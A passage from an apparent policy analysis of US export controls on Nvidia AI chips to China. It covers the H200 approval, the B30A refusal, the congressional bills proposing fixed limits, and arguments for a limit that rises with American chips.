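Trump also said in late October that he expected to discuss Blackwell with President Xi Jinping of China. After the two met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, he said the subject had not come up. According to press accounts, several of his senior advisers had opposed a sale. On November 4 his press secretary said the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China "at this time". Within days, reporters learned that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the B30A.

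The administration gave no reasons for its objection to the B30A and published no performance limit that the chip had exceeded. Nvidia therefore could not tell whether a chip with 40 percent of a B300's computing power would have passed, or whether the administration objected to Blackwell itself.

### The H200 decision and its 25 percent charge

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies, but that Blackwell and Rubin were not part of the deal. The decision came after the summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

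The first boundary was a list of product names. BIS set numerical limits in the rule it released on January 13, 2026. It had to find limits that fit a decision the President had already made, and its press release presents the rule as following from his announcement.

The H200 and the H20 are both Hopper chips from about the same time, so the H200 was not the H20's successor. Nvidia built the H20 for China and the H200 for other markets. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

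The H200 is also closer in performance to the rejected B30A than the two decisions suggest. The B30A's estimated total processing performance (TPP) is about 70 percent higher, mostly because of its 4-bit speed. At 16 bits it would be only about 14 percent faster than the H200, and its memory bandwidth would be lower. Performance could still explain why the administration treated the two chips differently, but Trump described the cutoff in terms of generations, and it excluded Blackwell chips such as the B30A.

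The new charge was larger than the old one and had a firmer legal basis. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, instead of as a share of export revenue. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

Licenses followed from February 2026. Nvidia said in August that they covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers, but that may have been an understatement or may since have become outdated. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), confidential documents show that the Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips in exchange for a cut of the revenue. That total may include H20s. The policy was still in force in early December 2026, though Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips in November.

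### Blackwell in 2026

No approval of a Blackwell data-center chip for China had become public by early December 2026. In its August filing, Nvidia describes licenses for the H20 and the H200 but none for Blackwell. In China, Nvidia can still sell gaming and workstation chips that fall outside the controls, including some from the Blackwell generation.

In June, officials were trying to keep Chinese buyers from getting any Blackwell data-center chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that they worried Chinese companies had obtained the chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS issued its guidance on where buyers are headquartered to try to prevent such purchases.

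In November, while in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, Trump told Fox News that he would allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years "because they'll have something else", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). On November 30, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported him as saying that China should not have access to Blackwell, in *Трамп заявил, что у Китая не должно быть доступа к передовым чипам* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant that China should not have access yet.

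This is the closest any official has come to a general answer about successors: China may buy a generation of chips once Americans have something better. But the wait would be longer than it was for the H200, which Nvidia had been shipping for about a year and a half when Trump approved it. Blackwell chips began shipping around the end of 2024, so a decision in late 2028 would come after about four years. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so if the wait is three years, another president will make the decision.

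### The six decisions compared

The table below gives each chip's figures against the measure that officials used.

| Decision | Measure | The chip's figures | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits that the A800 and H800 fit under | Link speed of 600 GB/s and TPP of 4,800, both needed for a restriction | A800: 400 GB/s, TPP 4,992; H800: 400 GB/s, TPP 15,832 | BIS, by published rule | About 12 months |
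| October 2023: A800 and H800 restricted, H20 fits under the new limits | TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | BIS, by published rule | Nearly 17 months for the H20; the thresholds remain |
| April 2025: license requirement for the H20 | The H20's own memory bandwidth and link speed | H20: 4,000 GB/s and 900 GB/s | The government, by direct notice | 3 months as a ban |
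| July and August 2025: H20 licenses | No new technical measure; 15% of revenue | H20: unchanged | Trump, after bargaining with Nvidia | About 4 months before the H200 decision overtook it |
| November 2025: B30A turned down | None published | B30A: TPP about 27,000 | The White House | Still in force in December 2026 |
| December 2025: H200 allowed | Named chips, then a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s; 25% charge | H200: TPP 15,832, 4,800 GB/s | Trump, then BIS by published rule | Still in force in December 2026 |

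BIS settled two of the six questions by publishing rules, one in 2022 and one in 2023. The government settled a third by direct notice. Trump or his White House decided the other three. Two of those decisions were negotiated and came with a price, and one was a refusal. Of the three, BIS later turned only the H200 decision into a published rule.

President Biden's administration broadly controlled chip exports to China through rules and Trump's through deals, but that pattern is based on only six decisions, nearly all of them about one company. Even the Biden administration began with a private letter to Nvidia, in August 2022, before it published anything.

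The way export permission was decided affected whether Nvidia could predict how its next chip would be treated. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could check the H800 against two published numbers and start selling it. Under the 2025 deals, it could not reliably infer from the H20's approval whether the B30A would be approved. But even a published rule gave limited certainty, because BIS could change it. BIS rewrote its first rule after seeing which chips had passed, and the H800 lost its market after less time on sale than the A800.

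The highest total processing performance (TPP) that China could lawfully buy from Nvidia in a data-center chip fell and then recovered, rather than rising steadily as chips improved. It was 15,832 in mid-2023, with the H800, and fell to 2,368 with the H20. The April 2025 license requirement lowered it only a little further, because Nvidia could still sell chips with much less bandwidth, such as the L20, which has a TPP of about 1,900. By 2026 it was back at 15,832 with the H200, which has the same computing power as the H800 but more than twice the link speed and about 43 percent more memory bandwidth.

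Meanwhile, the chips sold in the United States had become more powerful. In 2023 the H800 matched the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Nvidia chip on the American market. When Trump approved the H200, it had 29 percent of the TPP of a B300. Whether Washington had loosened its limit by then depends on whether one compares the H200 with the chips China could buy earlier or with those American customers could buy at the time.

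### Evasion or compliance?

Raimondo complained that Nvidia had designed chips to defeat the purpose of the controls. Nvidia replied that it had stayed under the limit the government had published.

The export regulations make it an offense to take any action with intent to evade them. BIS has announced no such charge against Nvidia over the A800, H800 or H20. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* reports that Congress opened an investigation in April 2025 into whether Nvidia had broken earlier export rules. Selling an unlisted chip below the thresholds does not break those rules, and Nvidia sold its variants openly under their own names.

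The government's account of its 2023 rewrite partly supports the company. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) divides the changes into new parameters and new measures against circumvention, and it lists the removal of link speed under the parameters. This suggests that BIS saw the A800 and H800 mainly as evidence that its test was flawed. But BIS also described the density limit as a way to prevent future workarounds.

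Officials had also wanted to leave American companies something to sell. The Taipei Times reported that part of the strategy in 2022 was to avoid a shock that would make Chinese buyers abandon American chips and put more effort into their own. A chip industry executive described the problem as how "to not be immediately disruptive" while weakening China's capability over time. A limit with that aim has to leave chips below it legal to sell, so it's hard to call a company evasive for making them.

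The critics have a stronger case about the effect. The H800 kept all of the H100's TPP, and a slowdown of 10 to 30 percent is small for a control meant to hold back a rival's military AI. One industry source told Reuters that a company such as Alibaba could pay the difference if the slower chips doubled the cost of a training run from $10 million to $20 million.

The H20 is a different case, although Raimondo's warning applied equally to any chip redesigned to get around a limit. To fit under the 2023 limits, Nvidia had to cut TPP by 85 percent from the H800's level. The H20 was still valuable for its bandwidth, which BIS had chosen not to limit.

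China's market regulator has also objected to these chips, but because they are degraded. According to Nvidia, the regulator preliminarily found in September 2025 that offering them to Chinese customers was discriminatory and broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

"Compliance" is the more accurate word for all three chips, even though the H800 defeated much of the purpose of the 2022 rule. A chip could pass BIS's test by staying below the limit on either of two measures, and Nvidia reduced the one its customers would miss least, as any competent chipmaker would have done.

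## The case for a fixed limit

Some members of Congress think the White House should not decide chip by chip what China may buy. They want to write a performance ceiling into law and keep it fixed as American chips improve. Every successor chip would be barred from China until Congress changed the law or officials used a power the law gave them.

A fixed limit has support in both parties. In December 2025 the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act in the Senate. Ricketts predicted that the law would let American companies "widen our compute lead exponentially" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). If the limit stays fixed while American chips keep improving, the gap between them grows without anyone having to act. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic sponsor, called sales of advanced chips to China "tantamount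 to surrendering a vital U.S. advantage". Senator Elizabeth Warren said, "Don't send chips to China" (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Outside Congress, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that selling China modified Blackwell chips would "unilaterally surrender our greatest AI advantage", as quoted in thezvi's *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. FDD Action, American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation support a second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. But opposing one sale does not mean supporting a permanent ceiling, and neither bill would create one.

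### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200. That version was mainly about procedure. BIS could still have licensed any chip, even a Blackwell, once it had given Congress a national security strategy and 30 days' notice of the license.

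Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with Warren and four others. The bill sets a fixed limit and sorts data-center chips into two classes.

The bill would require an export license for any covered chip sold to buyers located in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to their subsidiaries abroad. A chip is **covered** if it reaches the thresholds in entry 3A090 or any of three bandwidth limits: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links to other chips, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. The H20 is covered because of its bandwidth, so the bill would put into law the license requirement that the government imposed on it by letter in April 2025, replacing the letter's vague "combination" of bandwidths with a number.

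A **restricted** chip cannot get a license at all, because BIS must deny every application. A chip falls into this class in either of two ways:

- It has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 21.
- Its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and it reaches the ordinary 3A090 thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800.

The date in the second item matters more than any of the numbers. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,920, could still get a license because it is old enough, while a chip launched in 2027 could not, even with a TPP of 5,000. The Senate bill would therefore settle the cutoff date question that BIS's January 2026 rule left open, and it would do so by excluding the new chip.

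Banks describes the bill as codifying the administration's existing controls. But the bill goes further than a presumption of denial, because it would give BIS no discretion over a restricted chip.

The one gap is that the restricted class has no bandwidth test. A new chip with roughly the H20's computing power and several times its memory bandwidth would still be eligible for a license, and like the H20, it would be useful for running trained models.

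### What Congress could do about a license

For a covered chip that is not restricted, such as the H200, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. The wait doubles for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually away. BIS would also have to certify several things, among them that:

- the buyer has not supported Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and will not
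- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans
- the sale will not harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power.

Mast's original bill also let Congress block a license by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. Lawfare, a national security publication, compares this oversight to the procedure for arms sales. The Senate version dropped that power. Mast restored it in a June 2026 proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which otherwise closely follows the Senate text.

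Congress would struggle to block a sale, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and a president whose administration has just approved a sale is unlikely to sign. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

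The certifications could matter more, because officials would have to sign them. Almost any large sale adds to China's computing power and so narrows the American lead a little, which means that a literal reading of the last condition would block almost all of them. Under a looser reading, officials could approve a series of sales that are each too small to harm the lead, since the bill does not tell BIS to consider their combined effect.

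### When the period ends

The Senate text's ban on restricted chips has no end date. After 18 months, the only change is in who may redefine which chips are restricted. News reports instead describe the act as an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, which suggests that sales could resume on a known date.

BIS would gain that power 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. BIS could then change the thresholds if this did not harm national security and a majority of an interagency committee agreed. It would also have to consult Congress and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change. If BIS did nothing, the ban would continue.

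*Tech* (2026), a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted in July, reports that senators later shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. The two years are presumably those 24 months. That would also explain why Banks says "at least" 18 months.

If so, it matters when the clock starts. The U.S. Senate bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could delay the end of the ban by taking its time. But it would have a strong reason to hurry, because the bill cancels existing licenses for covered chips and makes BIS refuse all new ones until 14 days after the strategy arrives. An administration that wanted H200 sales to continue would have to write the strategy first, and doing so would start the clock on Blackwell.

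### The SAFE Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) is shorter and stricter. It has a single class of "advanced" chip and requires the Commerce Department to refuse every license for it, so Congress would have no sales to review.

The drafters set the bandwidth limits just above the H20's figures. Memory bandwidth must stay below 4,100 GB/s, and the H20 has about 4,000. Bandwidth to other chips must stay below 1,100 GB/s, and the H20 has 900. The two combined must stay below 5,000 GB/s, and the H20 totals 4,900. The limits on computing power are the same as in 3A090.

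Both bills state their numbers separately from entry 3A090, so BIS could not let more chips through by loosening the entry. The SAFE Chips Act also bars anything classified under 3A090, so BIS could widen the ban by tightening the entry. For the first 30 months, the limit could only become stricter. After that, the Commerce Department could change the numbers with a majority vote of another interagency committee and a briefing to Congress.

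The table compares how the bills would treat particular chips after any temporary freeze ends. The last chip is the hypothetical one from the discussion of the January rule.

| | SAFE Chips Act | OVERWATCH, House version (December 2025) | OVERWATCH, Senate version (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Not covered | License possible after notice to Congress | License possible after notice to Congress |
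| H200 | Denied | License possible after notice to Congress | License possible after notice to Congress |
| B200 | Denied | License possible after notice to Congress | Denied |
| New chip with a TPP of 18,000 | Denied | License possible after notice to Congress | Denied |
| When officials may change the thresholds | 30 months after enactment | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

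Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, and said it would write the Trump administration's current limits into law. Four days later Trump allowed exports of the H200, so the bill no longer matched the administration's policy. The Senate version of OVERWATCH, which Banks introduced the following April, did not rule out H200 exports. Five of its six sponsors had also sponsored the SAFE Chips Act.

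So within five months, largely the same senators raised the highest TPP of any chip that China could buy under their proposals from the H20's 2,368 to nearly 21,000. The increase applied only to one old generation, and new chips would face the same limits on computing power under either bill. That is a reasonable compromise, but it shows how much a "fixed" limit depends on what the President has already allowed when Congress sets it.

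The SAFE Chips Act has not advanced. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists its last action as referral to the Senate Banking Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The defense bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed this law every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

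Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version of this year's bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, the week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran, not to chips. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include OVERWATCH and two related bills, and on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed.

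The negotiators' text, more than 4,000 pages long, came out on December 8 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the President had to sign it.

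Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months. Banks's summary describes a ban of at least 18 months on "the most advanced" chips (WBIW, *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA*, 2026). For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports will not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. It could not issue blanket approvals. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block a license.

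Banks's summary gives no thresholds and doesn't mention the January 2026 date, the cancellation of existing licenses or the temporary freeze on new ones. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of these. If they dropped the date, the act would no longer automatically bar a new chip with a TPP of 18,000, and it would ban Blackwell-class performance rather than successors.

Even in its strict form, the ban might end before President Trump plans to allow Blackwell sales. If he signs the bill in December 2026 and the 18 months begin then, the ban will end in June 2028. In November he said he would allow the sales in two or three years, which means late 2028 at the earliest. The law would still protect against a change of mind. Trump already reversed himself on Blackwell once, in 2025, and a trade negotiation could lead him to do so again. Under the ban, he could not offer the chip to Xi Jinping,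 because BIS would be legally required to refuse its export.

### How much computing power is at stake

The best-known estimate for Blackwell comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published shortly before the White House rejected the B30A. The paper works through nine scenarios for 2026, which differ in what the United States would let China buy.

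Freifeld reported the results for Reuters. With no exports of powerful chips, the United States would have 30 times as much AI computing power as China. In the median scenario, it would have four times as much. In the worst scenario, where other American companies also sold comparable chips, China could gain more computing power during the year than the United States. *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* quotes Tim Fist, who co-wrote the analysis, as saying that exporting any meaningful quantity would amount to "functionally ending the export control regime".

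These results depend on two assumptions. First, the institute assumed that the B30A would offer half the performance of a B300 at half the price. A Chinese company could then get the same computing power for the same money by buying two B30As instead of one B300, apart from the cost of housing and connecting twice as many chips. The performance figure matches press reports of the chip's design. But Nvidia never sold the B30A, so nobody knows what it would have charged. Chinese buyers with few alternatives might have paid more per unit of computing power than Americans did.

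The assumption about supply matters more. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power without exports and the United States has 30. If selling chips to China doesn't reduce American supply, China needs another 6.5 units to bring the ratio down to four to one. If every chip sold to China is one that an American buyer goes without, China needs 5.2 units, because the American total shrinks as the Chinese total grows.

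Either way, China would be buying the equivalent of 17 to 22 percent of the American total. Reuters describes the median scenario as the export of "a small amount" of chips, but it is small only compared with the worst case. For China to buy as much as the United States, American buyers would have to give up nearly half of their supply, or manufacturers would have to produce almost twice as much. The worst case is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The median case is more plausible and would still be a very large change.

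The 50 percent cap in the January rule sets an upper bound on exports of the H200, which the administration did approve. CNAS estimated that the cap would allow exports of chips with as much total computing power as about 900,000 H200s. Since the cap is half of American sales, that implies American purchases equivalent to about 1.8 million H200s. The estimate counts only the H200 and the MI325X. The older H100 also fits under the rule's performance limits, so the total would be higher if BIS licensed that chip as well.

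Chipmakers do not publish unit sales by model, so any such figure depends on estimates of how many chips Americans bought. The figure is also a ceiling, and the rule's condition on American supply may keep exporters from reaching it. Still, the approvals reported so far cover almost 580,000 Nvidia chips, about 64 percent of the estimate if all of them were H200s.

A cap of 900,000 H200s equals about 264,000 B300s by TPP, or about 396,000 at 16 bits, where the H200 compares better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, the biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. The cap would therefore allow China enough for at least one cluster of the largest size, though Chinese companies would probably divide the chips among themselves. Carnegie also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year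 without export restrictions. On that estimate, the cap would block more than half of those purchases.

These estimates make a good case for selling China few powerful chips, but they don't show that the performance limit has to stay where it is. The scenarios differ mainly in the number of chips, and Carnegie also describes the choice as one between a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and several million. A performance ceiling limits total computing power only if the chips below it are poor value. The institute's assumption about price weakens the case for such a ceiling, since a buyer who can get half the performance at half the price loses very little.

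### What happens as the permitted chip ages

Supporters of a fixed limit can reply that the chips below it will become poor value if Congress waits. The table shows the H200's performance as a share of each newer chip's, based on the makers' figures.

| Compared with | TPP | 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 44% | 44% | 60% |
| B300 | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| Rubin | about 11% | about 25% | about 22% |

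A Chinese company would need about nine H200s to match the TPP of one Rubin chip, and it would have to house, power and connect all nine. By the same measure, 900,000 H200s equal 264,000 B300s but only about 102,000 Rubins. The H200's relative performance declines more slowly at 16 bits. The SAFE Chips Act would set the limit near the H20, so the permitted chip would have less than 2 percent of Rubin's TPP.

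Critics object that a limit like this becomes a complete ban that no one voted for. 3DTested's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* points out that Nvidia and AMD would have had to rely on the H20 and its AMD counterpart to compete with China's latest processors for 30 months. Nvidia had made a similar complaint about the first limits in 2023. Chinese customers would eventually stop buying the permitted chips, and American companies would lose the revenue and the customers while sales were still legal.

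The critics are right that sales will fall under a fixed limit, but this can take years. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, which Nvidia was already developing in 2022, and Chinese buyers were still seeking the H200 in 2026. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, although it had told investors to expect nothing from that market. An 18-month ban would cover perhaps one new generation, which is too short to make the H200 worthless. The objection is much stronger against a limit that stays fixed for five years or more.

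Supporters also argue, more directly, that the loss of commercial use is the purpose of the limit. If advanced chips strengthen China's military and its AI companies, a permitted chip that nobody wants does no harm. Ricketts wanted the lead to widen, and it cannot widen exponentially while China keeps buying chips that are nearly as good.

That answer is consistent, but it means abandoning the officials' 2022 aim of not driving Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers. Whether that is wise depends largely on how many good chips China can make.

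Predictability is the better argument for a fixed limit, at least while the limit lasts. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company could tell from a launch date and a few measurements that BIS would refuse its new chip, without guessing what the White House might accept. The SAFE Chips Act is less clear about borderline chips, because it also bars those that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to the listed ones. A chip could therefore pass every numerical test and still be illegal to sell.

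Under both bills, companies can be certain of the limit only until officials regain the power to change it. A company designing a chip for 2029 would know the limit for 2027 but have to guess the later one. Congress could solve that by fixing the limit for longer, but the permitted chip would then fall further behind newer chips. Coons, who sponsored the SAFE Chips Act, also wanted the world's infrastructure to be "built on the American tech stack", but if the limit stayed fixed for long enough, China would have to build its own on other technology.

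## The case for a limit that rises with American chips

Supporters of a rising limit share Coons's aim of a world that runs on American technology. They argue that Chinese companies will keep using it only if the chips they can buy keep improving, so the permitted chip should advance whenever American chips do, while remaining some distance behind the best. Nobody has turned this idea into a law or regulation for AI chips. It appears mostly in remarks by officials and Nvidia's chief executive, who have described how far behind the permitted chip should be in several ways.

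### How far behind

In a CNBC interview on July 15, 2025, just after the administration agreed to license the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the limit in terms of rank. He said that China did not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chip. "I think fourth best is where we've come out that we're cool," he said, as reported in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* (Kurtenbach, 2025).

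The ranking was loose. By TPP, the H20 trailed the B300, B200, H200, H100 and A100, the last of which dates from 2020. The H100, the fourth best of these, had nearly seven times the H20's TPP. A chip's rank also depends on how many products the company sells. Once Rubin is on sale, the H200 will be Nvidia's fourth-best chip, behind Rubin, the B300 and the B200. But if Nvidia sells two versions of Rubin, the B200 will be fourth best, and it has more than twice the H200's TPP.

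In August 2025, President Trump said he might allow China a "somewhat enhanced — in a negative way — Blackwell", with 30 to 50 percent taken off, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Open to a Scaled-Back Nvidia Blackwell for China* (2025) reports. He didn't specify whether the cut would apply to computing power, memory bandwidth or both. By November 2026 he was expressing the limit as a delay instead of a percentage, saying that China could have Blackwell in two or three years.

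Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has given no measure for setting such a limit. His January 2026 statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" is the broadest official endorsement of a moving limit. According to ArentFox Schiff, he added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". But the rule he was announcing has fixed numbers and no schedule for raising them.

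Among those who want the limit to rise, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has asked for the most. In January 2026 he told financial analysts that the H200 was competitive in China but "won't be competitive forever". He said Nvidia would have to offer Blackwell and Rubin there "in time", and that American regulation would have to evolve too. Zuhair, who takes these remarks from Nikkei Asia in *NVIDIA CEO Doesn’t Rule Out ‘Rubin’ for China*, guesses that Rubin might reach China two to three years after it becomes mainstream elsewhere.

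Huang put the principle differently when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said America should get the most advanced chips first and "be able to access more of them than ..." (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Taken literally, this is a loose limit, because a head start of one month and a slightly larger share of the chips would satisfy it. In his written statement, Huang did not repeat the call for Blackwell and Rubin in China, and he said that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

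### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

The main argument for all these versions is that buyers who keep using American chips remain dependent on them. Lutnick made this argument in the same interview. Quartz quotes him as saying that the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that China would keep buying. According to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, he also wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which is the chips and the software used to program them.

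Nvidia's software makes it expensive to switch to another company's chips. Most AI developers who use Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, its programming platform, and on code libraries that engineers have tuned for it over many years. Huawei's chips use different software, so a company that moves to them has to adapt its programs, find new bugs and retrain its engineers. If it can buy an Nvidia chip that is somewhat better than Huawei's best, it has little reason to switch.

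Huawei then loses the sale and also customers who would have reported faults and written software for its chips, which would have made it easier for the next customer to switch to them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, stressed this side of the argument. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he opposed selling China the best and latest chips and called the H20 "deprecated", but thought it important to take market share from Huawei.

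If Huawei's chips improve and the permitted American chip does not, buyers will eventually have good reason to switch. Supporters of a rising limit would raise it before that happens, because a company that has already paid to switch may not come back.

There is some evidence that switching is hard. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips at Beijing's insistence and failed because of persistent technical problems. Moolenaar opposes a limit tied to American chips, but he accepts that sales can prolong China's reliance on American hardware.

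The argument is weaker on what the Chinese government will do. Beijing can order companies to accept the cost of switching, and technological self-reliance was already a priority. Lutnick's televised remark about addiction made matters worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, Chinese leaders found his comments insulting, and the effort to move companies off foreign chips intensified. Still, Beijing would not need to discourage purchases if Chinese companies preferred domestic chips, so its intervention suggests that many of them did not.

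Sales figures are inconclusive. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Supporters of sales can blame export controls for the loss, but Nvidia was selling weakened chips in China for much of that period, so the fall also shows that having an American product on sale was not enough to hold the market.

American policy has weakened the argument as well. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to cut off supply, and every time it does so, buyers learn to look elsewhere. Chinese companies lost access to the A800 and H800 in 2023 and to the H20 for three months in 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping even the chips that Washington had licensed. A rising limit would probably create more dependence if buyers believed it would last, but they have little reason to.

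The policy's two aims also trade off against each other. A chip keeps buyers dependent only if it is better than what they could get at home, but a better chip also improves their AI. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. If he was right, selling it did little harm but also did little to keep buyers on American technology.

### Two rules applied to three generations

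The size of the gap between the American chip and the permitted one matters less than how the gap changes over time, as two simple rules show. Under "one generation behind", China may buy the best chip of the previous generation. Under "half the leading chip", it may buy any chip with up to half the TPP of the best American chip. Moolenaar's letter lists a 50 percent cut as one way to tie the limit to American technology, and 50 percent is also the deepest cut Trump suggested.

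The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using the TPP figures given earlier.

| Leading chip | Its TPP | One generation behind | Half the leading chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 15,832 | 4,992 (A100) | 7,916 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 15,832 (H200) | 18,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 15,832 (H200) | 27,000 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 54,000 (B300) | about 70,000 |

From Hopper to Rubin, the permitted TPP grows almost 11-fold under the generation rule and almost ninefold under the half rule. With Rubin as the leading generation, the generation rule would allow more than two and a half times the January 2026 limit of 21,000, and the half rule more than three times.

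Under the generation rule, the limit would rise in large jumps. The rule would limit China to the H200 for as long as Blackwell was the newest generation, even after the B300 had replaced the B200. When Rubin went on sale, the permitted TPP would more than triple at once. Under the half rule, the limit would rise with each new product.

The rules also give different results for the B30A. It has half the B300's TPP, so it would just pass the half rule, but it would fail the generation rule because it is a Blackwell chip. The administration's decisions so far fit the generation rule better, because it allowed the H200 and refused the B30A while Blackwell was the leading generation. That could change once Rubin is the leading generation, because Trump's two- or three-year wait would keep Blackwell chips out of China well after the generation rule would have allowed them.

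A chipmaker could influence either limit. Nvidia decides what to call a generation. If it had presented the B300 as a new one, the generation rule would have allowed exports of the B200. The half rule depends on how officials measure the leading chip. If they counted Rubin's higher 4-bit speed, the limit would be 100,000 instead of 70,000.

The half rule has another weakness, similar to the one that let the H800 through in 2023. Rubin's TPP at 16 bits is about 64,000, below the limit of 70,000. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip with all of Rubin's 16-bit speed as long as it halved the speed at 8 and 4 bits. The buyer would lose a good deal, but much less than "half" suggests. Officials could prevent this by applying the percentage separately at each bit length and to memory bandwidth.

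The generation rule is harder to design around because it permits an existing product. It also fits better with the January rule's 50 percent cap, because the B300 would have large American sales by the time Rubin replaced it, while a chip designed to meet the half rule and sold only in China would have no American sales.

Neither rule stops the American lead from growing in absolute terms. Under the half rule, the gap in TPP between the best American chip and the best permitted one rises from about 7,900 with Hopper to about 70,000 with Rubin, while the ratio stays at two to one. Whether the gap or the ratio matters depends on what China would use the chips for. For competition between AI companies, the ratio is probably the better guide, because a company with half the computing power per chip can buy twice as many chips.

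### The computer export limits of the 1990s and 2000s

The United States has raised a performance limit on exports many times before. In the 1990s it controlled exports of high-performance computers by their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS measured raw computing power. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) points out that it did not measure how fast a machine would finish a particular task.

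In January 1996 President Clinton's administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no license for most sales to close allies in the first tier, and could sell essentially nothing to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq. China, India and Russia were in the third tier, where exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers without a license, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. The government later raised the civilian limit five times in two and a half years, the last time under President Bush.

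| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
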